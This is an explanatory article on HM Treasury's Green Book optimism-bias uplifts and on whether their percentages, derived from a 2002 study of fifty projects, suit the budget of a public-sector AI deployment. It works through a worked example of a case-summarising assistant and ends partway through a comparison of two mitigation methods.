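# Fixed optimism-bias uplifts for AI deployment budgets: the UK Green Book method and whether AI track records could set the percentages

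## Optimism-bias uplifts and the parts of an AI deployment budget

An optimism-bias uplift is a percentage that officials add to a project's estimated cost or duration, because projects tend to cost more and take longer than planners expect. In the United Kingdom the practice comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the finance ministry's manual for appraising public spending. Government departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow the manual when they propose to spend significant sums. The Treasury also publishes a short table of standard uplifts for buildings, civil engineering, equipment and outsourcing. The table has no row for artificial intelligence, so an official budgeting for an AI system has to borrow a percentage from an older kind of project. The alternative would be to base the percentage on the track record of AI projects.

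### A forecast that overran

Suppose a council plans an online form for parking permits. Its digital team lists the tasks, prices them, and forecasts a cost of £40,000 and a launch in ten weeks. The form goes live after fifteen weeks and costs £52,000.

The £40,000 is the base estimate, the forecast before anyone adds an allowance for risk or optimism. The £52,000 is the outturn, meaning what the project actually cost; the word applies to actual duration as well. The gap between them, as a share of the estimate, measures the optimism bias:

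(outturn − estimate) ÷ estimate = (£52,000 − £40,000) ÷ £40,000 = 30%

For duration the same sum gives 50%.

One late form may just be bad luck, but luck is no longer a good explanation if the council's last twenty forms overran by 30% on average. HM Treasury reserves the term optimism bias for this kind of pattern, a "demonstrated systematic tendency" to be over-optimistic about costs, benefits or duration. The council corrects for it with an uplift. When the team estimates its next form at £60,000, the council adds 30%, or £18,000, and plans for £78,000.

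This works only if the base estimate contains no padding. If a team has already raised its £60,000 to be safe, its caution will be counted twice. An uplift based on the average past overrun makes forecasts right on average, but many individual projects will still go over budget. A council that wanted to stay within budget on four projects in five would use the 80th percentile (P80), the overrun that four in five of its past projects did not exceed.

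### Plans and track records

The council's team forecast from its own plan, which allotted days to design and testing. It could instead have forecast from how the last twenty forms turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew this distinction in the late 1970s, in work on why people expect their own tasks to finish on time even when they know that similar tasks ran late. They named this error the planning fallacy. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called forecasting from the plan the "inside view" and forecasting from the record of similar cases the "outside view".

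A plan can budget only for the problems that planners foresaw. Outturns from past projects include the cost of every problem that occurred, foreseen or not, so a forecaster can use them without knowing what will go wrong next time. An LSE blog post on the HS2 railway cites Lovallo and Kahneman for the point that nobody can foresee all the details of a very large and complex project. Technology projects have the same problem. SCL's *Reference Class Forecasting and Realistic Tech Contracts* (2017) asks why planners keep producing unrealistic estimates when they know, or should know, that similar projects overran.

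Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster picks a set of finished projects that resemble the new one (the reference class), works out the forecast error of each, and uses the distribution of those errors to correct the new forecast. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report in *Reference class forecasting* that its use in policy has grown, particularly since the work of the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, but that questions about its validity and limits remain open. The method depends heavily on finding projects that resemble the new one, which is easy for a parking form when twenty others have been built, but it is much less obvious which projects resemble a department's first AI system.

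### Business case stages and contingency

A government project normally goes through three versions of its business case, the document decision makers rely on to approve the spending. The strategic outline case gives the reasons for change and narrows a long list of options to a short one. The outline business case analyses the short list in detail and identifies a preferred option. The full business case follows procurement and sets out the final commercial, financial and management arrangements.

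The stage matters because an overrun is measured against a particular estimate. If a project costs £5 million after successive estimates of £3 million, £4 million and £4.8 million, its optimism bias is 67%, 25% or 4%, depending on which estimate the analyst uses. The UK government's *Cost estimating guidance*, written for infrastructure, calls for an estimate expressed as a range that narrows as the project develops. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which contains the standard table, ties its upper percentages to the outline business case and warns that earlier estimates may need higher ones.

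The Green Book uses "contingency" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. It means whatever remains of the optimism-bias adjustment after officials have dealt with some of the risks, plus the value of any identified risk they have not prevented. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) gives the example of a civil engineering project with a base estimate of £100 million and an uplift of 66%, which brings the estimate to £166 million. Officials then identify a risk that would add £30 million, and spend £10 million on a measure that removes it entirely. The adjustment falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the project's cost before the adjustment rises to £110 million. No other identified risk remains, so the contingency is £36 million.

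If another risk had remained, its value would have been added to the £36 million. That looks like double counting, because the overruns used to derive the 66% already include the effects of risks that struck past projects. Adding the value makes more sense for a risk that past projects did not face, and some AI risks may be of that kind.

HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026) places optimism bias in the economic case, which compares the options' value for money, and contingency in the financial case, which covers affordability. The project team does not usually get the contingency to spend. Government insures itself, so the department uses the contingency figure to judge its liabilities and how large a reserve it may need.

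### What the 2026 Green Book requires

Under the February 2026 edition of the Green Book, officials *must* adjust explicitly for optimism bias at the outset of an appraisal, raising estimated costs and durations and lowering estimated benefits. To set the size of the adjustments, they *should* draw on their organisation's own evidence, which HM Treasury defines as the average difference between what past appraisals forecast and what happened, on similar proposals by the same body or by similar bodies. A body with no such evidence *can* use the generic values in the supplementary guidance.

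The Treasury therefore ranks a fixed percentage from its table as the second-best choice. Its older guidance, *Optimism Bias*, has the same order of preference. It encourages departments without a specific evidence base to collect data for future estimates and, "in the meantime", to use the best available data. The official web page for the table, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), dates from April 2013 and shows no later update, and the worked examples of June 2026 still cite that version. The percentages date back to a 2002 study.

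The rule allows an uplift specific to AI. It accepts the forecast errors of "similar public bodies" as evidence, so several departments could pool their AI records, and each could use the resulting uplift before finishing a dozen AI projects of its own. If the Treasury published that uplift as a standard percentage, it would still be a fallback for departments with no better record, but it would fit AI projects better than a figure from a mixed class of equipment and software.

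### What an AI deployment costs

In an invented example, a department wants an AI assistant to summarise case files for its caseworkers. At the outline business case stage, its team estimates that the system will cost £4 million to build and integrate and £1 million a year to run for three years, and that it will take 18 months to deploy. The base estimate is therefore £7 million, made up of £4 million in capital expenditure (building and integrating the system) and £3 million in operating expenditure (running it).

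A full budget for such a system has at least six parts. This working division is compiled from several guides and has no official standing.

| Part | What it pays for in the example | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and data work | Connecting the assistant to the case system; cleaning and organising old files | Mostly before launch |
| Licences or model use | The supplier's charge, by user or by amount of text processed | Every year of use |
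| Staff checking | Caseworkers' time comparing summaries with the files | Every year, rising with the caseload |
| Evaluation | Tests before launch; measurement of accuracy and effects afterwards | Before and after launch |
| Incident response | Tracing a run of bad summaries, suspending the assistant, reopening cases | When something goes wrong, plus the cost of staying ready |
| Exit or replacement | Moving to another supplier or model and testing again | At the end of the contract, or sooner |

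A general budget line for "development" can easily hide data work and evaluation. *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Projects* (2026), a short paper from ISBSG, a non-profit that collects records of software projects, recommends adding data preparation, model training and tuning, and evaluation to ISBSG's project questionnaire as separate categories of effort. ISBSG also expects AI projects to spend a larger share of their effort on specification and design than ordinary software projects do, because the team has to frame the problem, find the data and define acceptable behaviour before the system produces anything. It has no sample of AI projects to confirm this.

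A department has to budget for evaluation early, because it cannot measure what the assistant changed unless it has measured how caseworkers did without it. In its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), the UK government asks teams to consider evaluation as early as possible in the design. *Evaluating and prioritising AI projects*, from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, includes questions about continuing monitoring, training for affected staff and plans for discontinuing the project. For IT services bought for a fixed period, HM Treasury's Green Book tells appraisers to consider the end of the contract and the cost of transferring to another system.

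In the example, the £4 million covers integration, data work and testing before launch, and the £1 million a year covers model use, support and routine evaluation. Nobody has yet priced staff checking, incident response or exit. Such gaps cause problems for anyone who later uses the project as evidence. If the outturn includes the cost of staff checking and the estimate did not, the records will show a large overrun even though every price in the estimate was right.

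HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives no standard uplift for operating expenditure except on outsourcing projects, because the consultants who produced the table lacked the data. Unless the department treats the assistant as an outsourced service, the £3 million of running costs in its £7 million budget has no standard uplift. Most of the unpriced parts would also fall into this category.

### The risk budget

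"Risk budget" here means the money and time a department allows above the base estimate for overruns and for failures of the AI system in use. It is wider than the Green Book's contingency, which is only money. An uplift based on past projects can set the allowance for overruns. It may help little in setting the allowance for failures, since a system can be delivered on time and on budget and still mislead the people who rely on it.

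HM Treasury's Green Book divides the cost of risks like these into three kinds. Impact costs arise when the risk materialises, correction costs pay for putting things right, and prevention costs pay for making the event rarer or milder. Suppose the assistant leaves a medical letter out of a summary and a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim as a result. The claimant's loss is an impact cost. Reopening the case and searching for others like it is a correction cost. Paying caseworkers to check summaries against the files is a prevention cost.

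HM Treasury requires officials to include prevention costs in a proposal's core costs. So once the department decides to have staff check the assistant's work, the cost of checking belongs in the base estimate, and the risk budget covers the errors they miss. The department also cannot assume that the assistant will reduce errors overall. The Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits Framework* (2026), guidance for officials who write digital business cases, lists fewer incorrect decisions among the possible benefits of AI but cautions that automated tools may sometimes increase them.

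### The nearest thing to an AI uplift

No government or research institute appears to have published an optimism-bias uplift specific to AI as of December 2026. This conclusion is firmer for the UK than for other countries, where an internal figure could easily go unnoticed. The Treasury's recent reforms have not added one. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) lists its new guidance as a shorter Green Book, a single guide to business cases and a set of worked examples, with no new table of uplifts. The UK government's *Performance review of digital spend* planned supplementary guidance on digital business cases, but with a particular emphasis on legacy technology.

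The closest substitute is in the Digital and Data Benefits Framework, which has a chapter on AI and an annex on optimism bias. There, the Government Digital Service repeats the Treasury's preference for real data from past or similar projects. Where teams have no such data, it puts every digital, data and technology project, including AI, in the Treasury's "equipment/development" category and tells them to start by raising costs by 200% and cutting benefits by 54%.

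The 54% appears to be a mistake. In HM Treasury's table, it is the upper uplift for the *duration* of equipment and development projects. The Treasury gives no percentage for benefits, again for lack of data. The annex sets no uplift for duration. A team that followed it exactly would use a figure for delays to cut the assistant's expected benefits by more than half, and would leave the 18 months unchanged.

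## How the Treasury's percentages were derived

The Treasury used to allow for project risk partly through the discount rate, the annual percentage by which appraisers reduce the weight of future costs and benefits. Its recommended rate of 6% included an implicit margin for risk. This correction was crude because it treated every project alike and made late costs look small, so a sponsor could improve a project's figures by putting off its costs. A cost of £1 million in ten years' time counts as £558,000 today at 6%, compared with £709,000 at the 3.5% that the Treasury now recommends.

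When the Treasury revised the Green Book in 2002, it moved the allowance for risk out of the discount rate and into the estimates. To set the percentages, it commissioned Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy, to study how past projects had turned out. Every figure in today's standard table comes from that study, *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002).

### Fifty large projects

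The Treasury supplied a list of 60 projects, starting from departments' major capital programmes, and the consultants added 20. Each project had cost more than £40 million at 2001 prices, and together they covered about 20 years of procurement. Where a programme had more than ten suitable projects, only the largest went on the list. The consultants kept the 50 projects with reasonably complete records and dropped the other 30. The outcomes of those 30 are unknown, though projects with poor records may well have had other problems too.

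For each project, a researcher filled in a form with planned and actual dates, costs and benefits. The researcher then divided responsibility for any overrun among 21 named causes and a few "other" boxes, in shares adding up to 100%. Before calculating the overruns, the consultants converted costs to the prices of a single year so that inflation would not count as an overrun.

The consultants' published measure of delay, "works duration", covers only the time from contract award to completion, so a project that starts two weeks late and finishes two weeks late has no overrun. They also measured the whole period from business case to completion, but chose not to publish those results because the business cases dated from different stages and the time before contract award could exceed ten years.

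The projects were first sorted by sector, with information technology as a separate sector. They were then regrouped by type of project because overruns were similar across sectors (prisons had overrun by about as much as hospitals). That is a sensible reason for treating prisons and hospitals as one class of building. But the new grouping also put software and heavy machinery into a single type, "equipment/development", and the similarity between prisons and hospitals has no bearing on whether those two overrun alike.

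### Recorded averages and published bounds

The table below compares the average overruns that Mott MacDonald recorded with the upper and lower bounds that it recommended. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* on optimism bias adopted the recommended bounds unchanged. The recorded averages cover only traditional projects, meaning those without private finance. Each average may cover fewer projects than the number shown, because Mott MacDonald left out any project that lacked the relevant data.

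| Project type | Traditional projects in the sample | Works duration: recorded average | Works duration: upper / lower bound | Capital cost: recorded average | Capital cost: upper / lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 14 | 4% | 4% / 1% | 24% | 24% / 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 7 | 39% | 39% / 2% | 51% | 51% / 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3 | 34% | 20% / 1% | 44% | 44% / 3% |
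| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 | 15% | 25% / 3% | 66% | 66% / 6% |
| Equipment/development | 1 | 54% | 54% / 10% | 214% | 200% / 10% |
| Outsourcing | 1 | n/a | n/a | 41%* | 41% / 0%* |

*For outsourcing, the figures are for operating expenditure.

Eight of the eleven "upper bounds" are identical to the recorded average overruns, even though the consultants warned readers not to use those averages for current projects. They justified the label by arguing that project management had improved, so the average overrun of the past 20 years was about as bad as the worst overruns on recently finished projects. According to a footnote to the table, an overrun can exceed the upper bound.

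A department that applies the full upper bound therefore budgets for an average project from the 1980s and 1990s, with no extra margin for a worse one. The average is also a poor guide to a typical project. Across all projects with usable data, the mean capital overrun was 38% but the median was 19%, because a few very large overruns pulled up the mean.

The evidence that overruns had fallen is fairly good for construction. The Treasury's procurement unit collected annual returns from departments, which covered 807 construction projects in 1994–95. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the average capital overrun fell from 37.6% to 12%, and the average overrun in works duration fell from 19.1% to 8.5%. Mott MacDonald had no comparable series for equipment or software, but it reported that equipment and development projects tended to be abandoned once their overruns reached 150%. An average of completed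 projects omits the abandoned ones, and the published upper bound of 200% is above the level at which sponsors apparently gave up.

The lower bounds are targets for the optimism bias that should remain when a well-managed project awards its contract. The consultants said that these figures allowed for improvements during the study period and for procurement practices introduced in the previous five years, but the chapter that explains the table contains no calculation for them. For equipment/development, the bounds are 190 percentage points apart, so the result depends far more on officials' judgement of how well they have managed the risks than on the starting figure. The LSE post on HS2 recommends a range of only 10 percentage points, to give policymakers less freedom to choose a number.

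Judgement also changed three of the upper bounds. The largest changes were to works duration in civil engineering, where standard projects had overrun by 34% and non-standard ones by 15%. The consultants had expected the opposite, and explained that the standard group was mainly road schemes, which are vulnerable to environmental problems. The published figures restore the expected order, with 20% for standard projects and 25% for non-standard ones. They may well be a better guide to future projects than three road schemes could provide, but they are expert opinion rather than measurements.

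The third change reduced the capital uplift for equipment/development from 214% to 200%. The consultants again showed no calculation. Where the 214% came from matters much more than the rounding.

### The row that covers software

Mott MacDonald described the 214% as "greatly affected by a single project". Only two of the 50 entries in its project list are under equipment/development. One is the Defence Fixed Telecommunications Service, a privately financed contract for which the study has no capital figure. The other is the Faslane Shiplift, a lift for raising nuclear submarines at a naval base on the Clyde in Scotland. Unless the consultants used a project they did not list, the 214% is the cost overrun on the Shiplift alone, and the 54% is its delay.

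The causes recorded for this row fit that reading. The researchers attributed 58% of the capital overrun to an inadequate business case, 19% to environmental impact, 12% to involving the contractor too late in the design, and 11% to a complicated contract. They attributed none of it to innovation or technology. This breakdown would be strange for a software project but is quite plausible for a huge structure built beside a Scottish loch.

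The lift belonged to a programme of 110 construction projects that prepared the Navy's bases and yards for Trident submarines. Blackhurst, in *Trident base costs rise by pounds 800m*, reported findings by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that the programme's cost had risen by 72% and the work had finished a year late. Officials had awarded contracts well before the designs were firm, using a standard government contract that assumed the designs were largely complete. When worries about earthquakes led to redesign during construction, the contractors demanded more time and money. The contingency fund had run out by the end of 1990. The lift was as high as an 11-storey building and as long as Wembley Stadium. In May 1990, the defence minister Archie Hamilton put its latest approved cost at £147 million, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament.

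A department that signs an AI contract before it has settled what its caseworkers need will probably pay for changes later, as the Ministry of Defence did. Mott MacDonald made a similar point when it defended the high figures for this row. It said they were within the range it expected from experience, because the requirements of equipment and development projects are less tangible than those of construction and therefore harder to define.

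The sample's only equipment project supports the view that software projects overrun heavily, but a department cannot use it to decide whether to add 200% or 60%. A single observation has no spread, so it cannot provide an 80th percentile or a margin of error. If the sample had included a second equipment project that finished exactly on budget, the average overrun would have been 107%.

Outsourcing has the same problem, because its 41% appears to come from one contract, the Inland Revenue's partnership with the computer services company EDS. The researchers attributed that contract's whole overrun to an inadequate business case. The figure for standard civil engineering is little better. It is based on three road schemes, and one that had a major environmental problem strongly influenced the result. The rows for buildings and for non-standard civil engineering are better supported, with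 7 to 14 projects each.

### Weaknesses in the records

The consultants acknowledged that in some cases they could not tell whether an estimate already included a contingency. If it did, the measured overrun is too small, because the project had used up the contingency before it exceeded the estimate. They also had trouble finding out which year's prices a document used. Where it gave no base year, they assumed that the figures were in the prices of the year of the estimate or payment.

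Mixing business case stages probably pushes the results the other way. HM Treasury presents the upper bounds as averages at the outline business case stage, but for traditional projects some of the estimates came from the earlier strategic outline case, which is usually less accurate. This alone may make the percentages somewhat too high for a project that has reached the outline business case stage.

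Only a few projects had information on operating costs. Information on benefits was worse, because some business cases had never stated the expected benefits and most projects had no review after completion. Where a benefit had fallen short, the researchers estimated the shortfall from an interviewee's view or from the project's reduced capacity. The study's average shortfall of 2% for traditional projects is therefore very weak evidence of how far their benefits fell short.

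The shares for each cause came from interviews as well. Researchers had written guidance on what each cause meant, but an interviewee still had to decide, often years later, whether 40% or 60% of an overrun was due to a poor business case. The consultants acknowledged "a large degree of best judgement". They also excluded projects that finished under their estimates from these averages. The shares show what people blamed when a project went wrong, but not whether the same conditions were present in projects that went well.

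On several occasions, the consultants found evidence that sponsors had set their costs to match the figure needed for approval instead of estimating them properly, so some of the recorded bias was not optimism in the ordinary sense. An uplift based on outturns corrects for this too, as long as sponsors do not respond by lowering their figures further.

Other records available at the time showed much smaller overruns. Mott MacDonald compared its results with two benchmarking studies by the University of Bath, the returns to the Treasury's procurement unit, and a set of capital projects from the Supply Estimates, the government's published spending requests to Parliament.

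| Data | Projects | Capital overrun | Works duration overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath, pilot study | 60 | 6% (median) | 6% (median) |
| Bath, second study | 66 | 1% (median) | 12% (median) |
| Treasury procurement unit, 1994–95 | 807 | 12% (mean) | 8.5% (mean) |
| Supply Estimates, 1981–1998 | 283 | 19% (mean) | 18% (mean) |
| Mott MacDonald | up to 50 | 38% (mean), 19% (median) | 15% (mean), 7% (median) |

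The figures differ partly because three-quarters of the estimates in the Bath pilot included contingencies, which Mott MacDonald had tried to remove from its own, and because the procurement unit's projects were more recent. Mott MacDonald's results also differ from the Supply Estimates because each group in its sample contained one or two projects with very high overruns, usually innovative ones. The 2002 percentages therefore look cautious for ordinary construction, but the comparisons don't show whether they are cautious for software, since most are with construction projects.

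The sources also differ on whether overruns vary with project size. Mott MacDonald found no correlation between a project's size and its percentage overrun, and concluded that smaller projects were likely to have similar levels of bias. In the larger Supply Estimates sample, overruns rose with project size in every sector, though inflation may have caused some of this. The case-reading assistant's £4 million build cost is a tenth of the minimum project size in Mott MacDonald's 2002 sample. If the Supply Estimates pattern is real and holds for projects this small, the published percentages would be too high for the assistant.

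### The comparison with private finance

Eleven of the 50 projects used the private finance initiative (PFI), under which a private company finances and builds an asset, then operates it in return for regular payments from the public body. These projects seemed to perform far better than traditional ones. Their capital costs overran by 1% on average, compared with 47% for traditional projects, and their works took 1% less time than planned, compared with 17% more.

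At least part of the gap comes from the way the consultants measured it. They compared PFI outturns with the full business case, a much later estimate than those they used for traditional projects. As in the earlier £5 million example, a later estimate usually gives a smaller overrun, however well the project is managed. Capital costs were not comparable either. A public body has no planned capital spending on a PFI project, so the consultants counted only the extra payments it had to make during construction, as a percentage of the contract price. This measure would leave out any overrun that the contractor absorbed.

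Mott MacDonald acknowledged that the difference in stages made lower figures for PFI unsurprising. It still attributed much of the improvement to PFI itself, which transferred risks to the private sector and forced departments to define their requirements more carefully.

The Treasury later claimed that PFI had reduced cost and time overruns. Pollock, Price and Player (2007), in *An Examination of the UK Treasury's Evidence Base for Cost and Time Overrun Data*, reviewed the five studies the Treasury cited as evidence. They found that only one attempted to compare PFI with traditional procurement. They judged its results "uninterpretable" because of selection bias, basic flaws in the analysis and a sample of only 11 of 451 PFI projects. That number matches the 11 in the 2002 study. Pollock and colleagues concluded that the Green Book's guidance on comparing PFI with other methods was biased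 in favour of PFI.

Their criticism weakens the claims about PFI more than it weakens the upper bounds, which are based on traditional projects alone. It weakens the lower bounds more than the upper ones, because the lower bounds allow for new procurement practices and the consultants counted PFI among the changes that had reduced overruns. If PFI's advantage came largely from measuring against later estimates, a department has less reason to believe that good management can reduce a 200% bias to 10%.

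### The promised replacement

The Treasury's guidance soon followed the study. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), written for the Department for Transport, cites a 2003 version of the guidance and links it to the consultants' work. The current version, from 2013, has the same percentages.

In 2020 the Treasury reviewed the Green Book after critics alleged, among other things, that it favoured London and the South East. The review found no systematic bias in the method but found widespread poor practice, including a failure to apply optimism bias correctly. *The 2020 Green Book review and Refresh*, a slide presentation on the results, lists "new extended Optimism Bias values" first among the items planned for publication in early 2021.

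No such values appear to have been published by December 2026. The 66% in HM Treasury's 2026 worked example comes from projects all completed more than two decades earlier. Transport officials have had a larger dataset from the Department for Transport since 2020.

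## Applying the existing percentages to an AI deployment

The department planning the case-reading assistant has no record of past AI projects, so it has to use the standard table. HM Treasury's 2013 guidance sets out five steps for using it. Officials decide what type of project they have, start with the upper bound for that type, reduce it for the causes of overrun they have dealt with, apply the result to the estimate, and have the reductions independently confirmed. The choice of type and the size of the reductions are matters of judgement, and each can change this budget by millions of pounds.

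### Choosing the type of project

Two rows of the table could fit the assistant. Equipment/development covers the "development of software and systems", manufactured equipment and "leading edge projects". Outsourcing covers ICT services, maintenance and facilities management. The assistant has features of both because the department pays to connect a model to its case system and then pays a supplier every year to keep the service running.

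HM Treasury's general rule is to classify a project by its dominant characteristics. But it tells officials to treat the outsourcing and equipment/development elements of a larger project as separate projects within one programme. On that reading, the department splits the assistant in two. Building it counts as equipment/development, so the estimated cost rises from £4 million to £12 million (a 200% uplift) and the estimated duration from 18 months to 27.7 months (54%). Running it counts as outsourcing, so £3 million becomes £4.23 million (41%). The total rises from a base estimate of £7 million to £16.23 million.

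An official could defend other classifications:

| Classification | Build cost | Three years' running cost | Total | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base estimate, no uplift | £4m | £3m | £7m | 18 months |
| Build as equipment/development, no uplift on running costs | £12m | £3m | £15m | 27.7 months |
| Build as equipment/development, running as outsourcing | £12m | £4.23m | £16.23m | 27.7 months |
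| Everything as outsourcing, with the build recovered through annual fees | – | £9.87m | £9.87m | 18 months |

In the last row, the supplier does the integration itself and recovers the £4 million through its fees, so the department buys only an ICT service, for £7 million. The software and the work are the same as before, but the new payment terms cut the budget by £6.36 million, nearly as much as the whole base estimate. They also cut almost ten months from the schedule, because the table has no duration uplift for outsourcing. A supplier on a fixed fee would carry some of the risk of an overrun, which would justify part of the saving, but the fixed fee wouldn't make the integration any faster.

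The Government Digital Service's instruction to classify every digital project as equipment/development excludes the cheapest classification. It also applies a 200% uplift to a finished product that needs hardly any integration, which seems excessive. For the assistant, the split follows the Treasury's text most closely, since £4 million of integration work is software development by any ordinary definition. The 41% uplift on running costs has weaker evidence behind it, as it appears to come from a single tax-office contract.

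### Reducing the uplift for mitigation

Officials must always start with the upper bound, however well they think they have planned. They may then reduce it according to how far they have dealt with the contributory factors, the recorded causes of past overruns. HM Treasury gives each factor a percentage share of the optimism bias for each type of project. Officials give each factor a mitigation factor between 0 (not dealt with at all) and 1 (fully dealt with). The calculation is:

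uplift = upper bound × (1 − sum of (factor share × mitigation factor))

Suppose the department has made a start on four of the factors that affect the cost of equipment/development projects.

| Contributory factor | Share | What the department has done | Mitigation factor | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of innovation | 17% | Tried the assistant on a few hundred closed cases | 0.3 | 5.1% |
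| Inadequate business case | 18% | Agreed with caseworkers what a summary must contain | 0.6 | 10.8% |
| Poor contractor capabilities | 4% | Decided to consider only suppliers that have delivered a similar system | 1.0 | 4.0% |
| Poor project intelligence | 4% | Inspected a sample of the old files | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Seven other factors | 57% | Nothing yet | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 21.9% |

The uplift falls to 200% × (1 − 0.219), or about 156%, and the build cost falls from £12 million to £10.25 million. The seven unchanged factors are technology (18%), design complexity (10%), contract structure and late contractor involvement (7% each), and information management, the project team and legislation (5% each).

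Officials have to add the cost of mitigation measures to the forecast. In HM Treasury's example, a specialist hospital has an estimated capital cost of £100 million and an upper-bound uplift of 51%, which gives a forecast of £151 million. Mitigation reduces the uplift to 39% and costs £890,000, so the forecast falls to £139.89 million. If the department's trial, workshops and file inspection cost £250,000, its build cost comes to £10.5 million.

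The shares for duration give more weight to innovation and the business case (20% each) and to contractor capabilities (11%). The same four measures remove 31% of the bias, which lowers the uplift from 54% to about 37% and the assistant's duration from 27.7 months to 24.7. For outsourcing, an inadequate business case accounts for 52% of the bias and poor project intelligence for 32%. If the department's work on those two factors also covers the running contract, the 41% uplift falls to about 22%, and three years of running costs come to £3.65 million. That cuts the outsourcing uplift by nearly half, compared with about a fifth for the equipment uplift.

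HM Treasury provides no scale for scoring the mitigation factors. In the hospital example, the team gives 0.4 to a business case that still needs more detail. It gives contractor capabilities a full 1.0 for the decision, made at no cost, to consider only experienced firms. Another official could reasonably give a lower score because nobody has carried out that decision yet. For the assistant, each tenth of a point on the business case lowers the uplift by 3.6 percentage points, or £144,000. A reviewer who scored the caseworkers' requirements at 0.3 instead of 0.6 would add £432,000 to the budget.

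The shares are doubtful too. HM Treasury describes them as percentages of the recorded optimism bias, but they are very different from the causes that Mott MacDonald's researchers recorded for equipment projects (58% for the business case, nothing for innovation or technology). The consultants presumably adjusted the shares by judgement, as they did with some of the upper bounds. If the department used the recorded causes, its 0.6 for the business case would remove 34.8% of the bias and its other three measures would remove nothing. The uplift would be about 130%, giving a build cost of £9.2 million before the cost of the measures. The choice of shares therefore changes the estimate by £1 million.

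### How low an AI project can go

To reach the lower bound for equipment/development, a team has to remove 95% of the bias before it awards the contract, cutting the uplift from 200% to 10%. That may be impossible for an AI project. If a department can do nothing about technology (18%) or innovation (17%), then 35% of the bias remains even when every other factor scores 1.0. The lowest possible uplift is then 70%, which puts the assistant's build cost at £6.8 million, compared with £4.4 million at the lower bound. For duration, the same two factors make up 39% of the bias, which leaves an uplift of about 21% and a deployment time of nearly 22 months.

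A 70% uplift is higher than the 66% upper bound for non-standard civil engineering. By this method, a department that had managed its AI project as well as it could would still have to budget for a larger percentage overrun than the managers of a railway upgrade who had done nothing to reduce its risks.

Whether the two factors are beyond a department's control is debatable. HM Treasury lists technology among the external influences, alongside politics and the economy, and gives limits in technology, unexpected technological advances and computer viruses as examples. An AI project faces the first two, because the model may be unable to read the files well enough or the supplier may replace it halfway through the build. The department can't prevent either, but it can find out about many of the model's limits in a trial and negotiate a contract that lets it test a replacement before switching.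 Innovation should also become less of a problem once other departments have built similar assistants and are willing to share what went wrong.

It is more reasonable to assume that both factors are partly manageable. With the 0.3 that the department has already claimed for innovation, the minimum uplift is about 60%. If technology and innovation both reached 0.5, it would be 35%. Both figures are well above the lower bound of 10%, which is therefore a poor target for a department's first AI project. But this argument depends on the published shares. In the causes that the researchers recorded, technology and innovation contributed nothing, so there would be no such minimum.

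The choice of row matters even more once a project has mitigated what it can. In the outsourcing row, technology accounts for only 9% of the bias and the table gives no share for innovation, so a department that fully dealt with everything else could bring the 41% uplift down to about 5%. In the other row, the uplift would stay at 70%, even though the model and its chance of failing to read the files are the same.

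### Independent review and approval

HM Treasury requires "clear and tangible evidence" of mitigation before officials reduce an uplift, and someone independent should verify that evidence. The Treasury mentions the Gateway Review, in which people from outside the project examine it at set decision points. A reviewer could ask for the assistant's trial results and check that the closed cases included the scanned letters and handwritten notes that caseworkers receive. Without such a check, the people who want the project approved also decide how large its uplift should be.

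A £7 million project may get less scrutiny than a large one. According to the Teal Book, the UK government's manual for delivering projects, a department can approve spending within its delegated limit through its own process. It must still go to the Treasury with any proposal that is "novel, contentious" or likely to cause repercussions elsewhere in the public sector, and a first AI assistant for deciding claims may well qualify. It is also unclear how much analysis a project of this size needs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) acknowledged that the ministry had yet to issue guidance on how much detail is proportionate for business cases of different cost and complexity.

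If an uplift remains high, HM Treasury wants the approving body to withhold consent or attach conditions, such as further research and costing. A high figure may be acceptable in a strategic outline case but "would not normally be acceptable" in a full business case. HM Treasury does not define "high", but under any sensible definition an AI project that cannot get below 60% or 70% would struggle to get its full business case approved, and its sponsors would be tempted to claim mitigation they had not achieved. Conditional approval is the better response. The department could approve a paid trial, use the results to produce a new estimate, and then decide on the full £4 million.

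Some public bodies rely on expert judgement more directly. NHS England's *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* (2026) describes how it used experienced assessors and workshops to value each cost and benefit in the business cases for a large digital portfolio. It adjusted costs for optimism bias and gave each benefit a "confidence" percentage. One programme includes ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes. NHS England reduced that programme's 36 benefits to between 2% and 30% of their estimated value, and they still totalled £15.3 billion. It had less confidence in innovative services such as this and AI-enabled triage because the evidence for them is weaker.

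These cuts are much deeper than the 54% in the Government Digital Service's annex, and they vary by benefit. But they come from assessors' opinions in a workshop rather than from errors in past forecasts, so another department could not safely use them. NHS England published no matching percentages for costs. It is working with the Treasury on guidance better suited to modern digital delivery.

### The 2026 subtraction method

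In June 2026, HM Treasury published a worked example in which officials start from the same upper bound but subtract the money value of each risk they have prevented. This is the civil engineering example described earlier, in which preventing a £30 million risk reduces the adjustment from £66 million to £36 million. It uses no factor shares or mitigation factors, but the Treasury has not withdrawn the older method that uses them.

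The two methods can give quite different answers for the same measure. Suppose the department discovers that many old case files may be in a format the assistant cannot read. It thinks there is a 40% chance that it would have to convert them mid-project, which would add £1 million to the build, so it spends £200,000 at the start to prevent this. The starting adjustment is £8 million (200% of £4 million), and the department has taken no other measures.

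| Method | Reduction | Remaining adjustment | Build cost including prevention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 factor shares: project intelligence (4%) fully mitigated | £0.32m | £7.68m | £4.2m | £11.88m |
| 2026 subtraction, full value of the risk | £1m | £7m | £4.2m | £11.2m |
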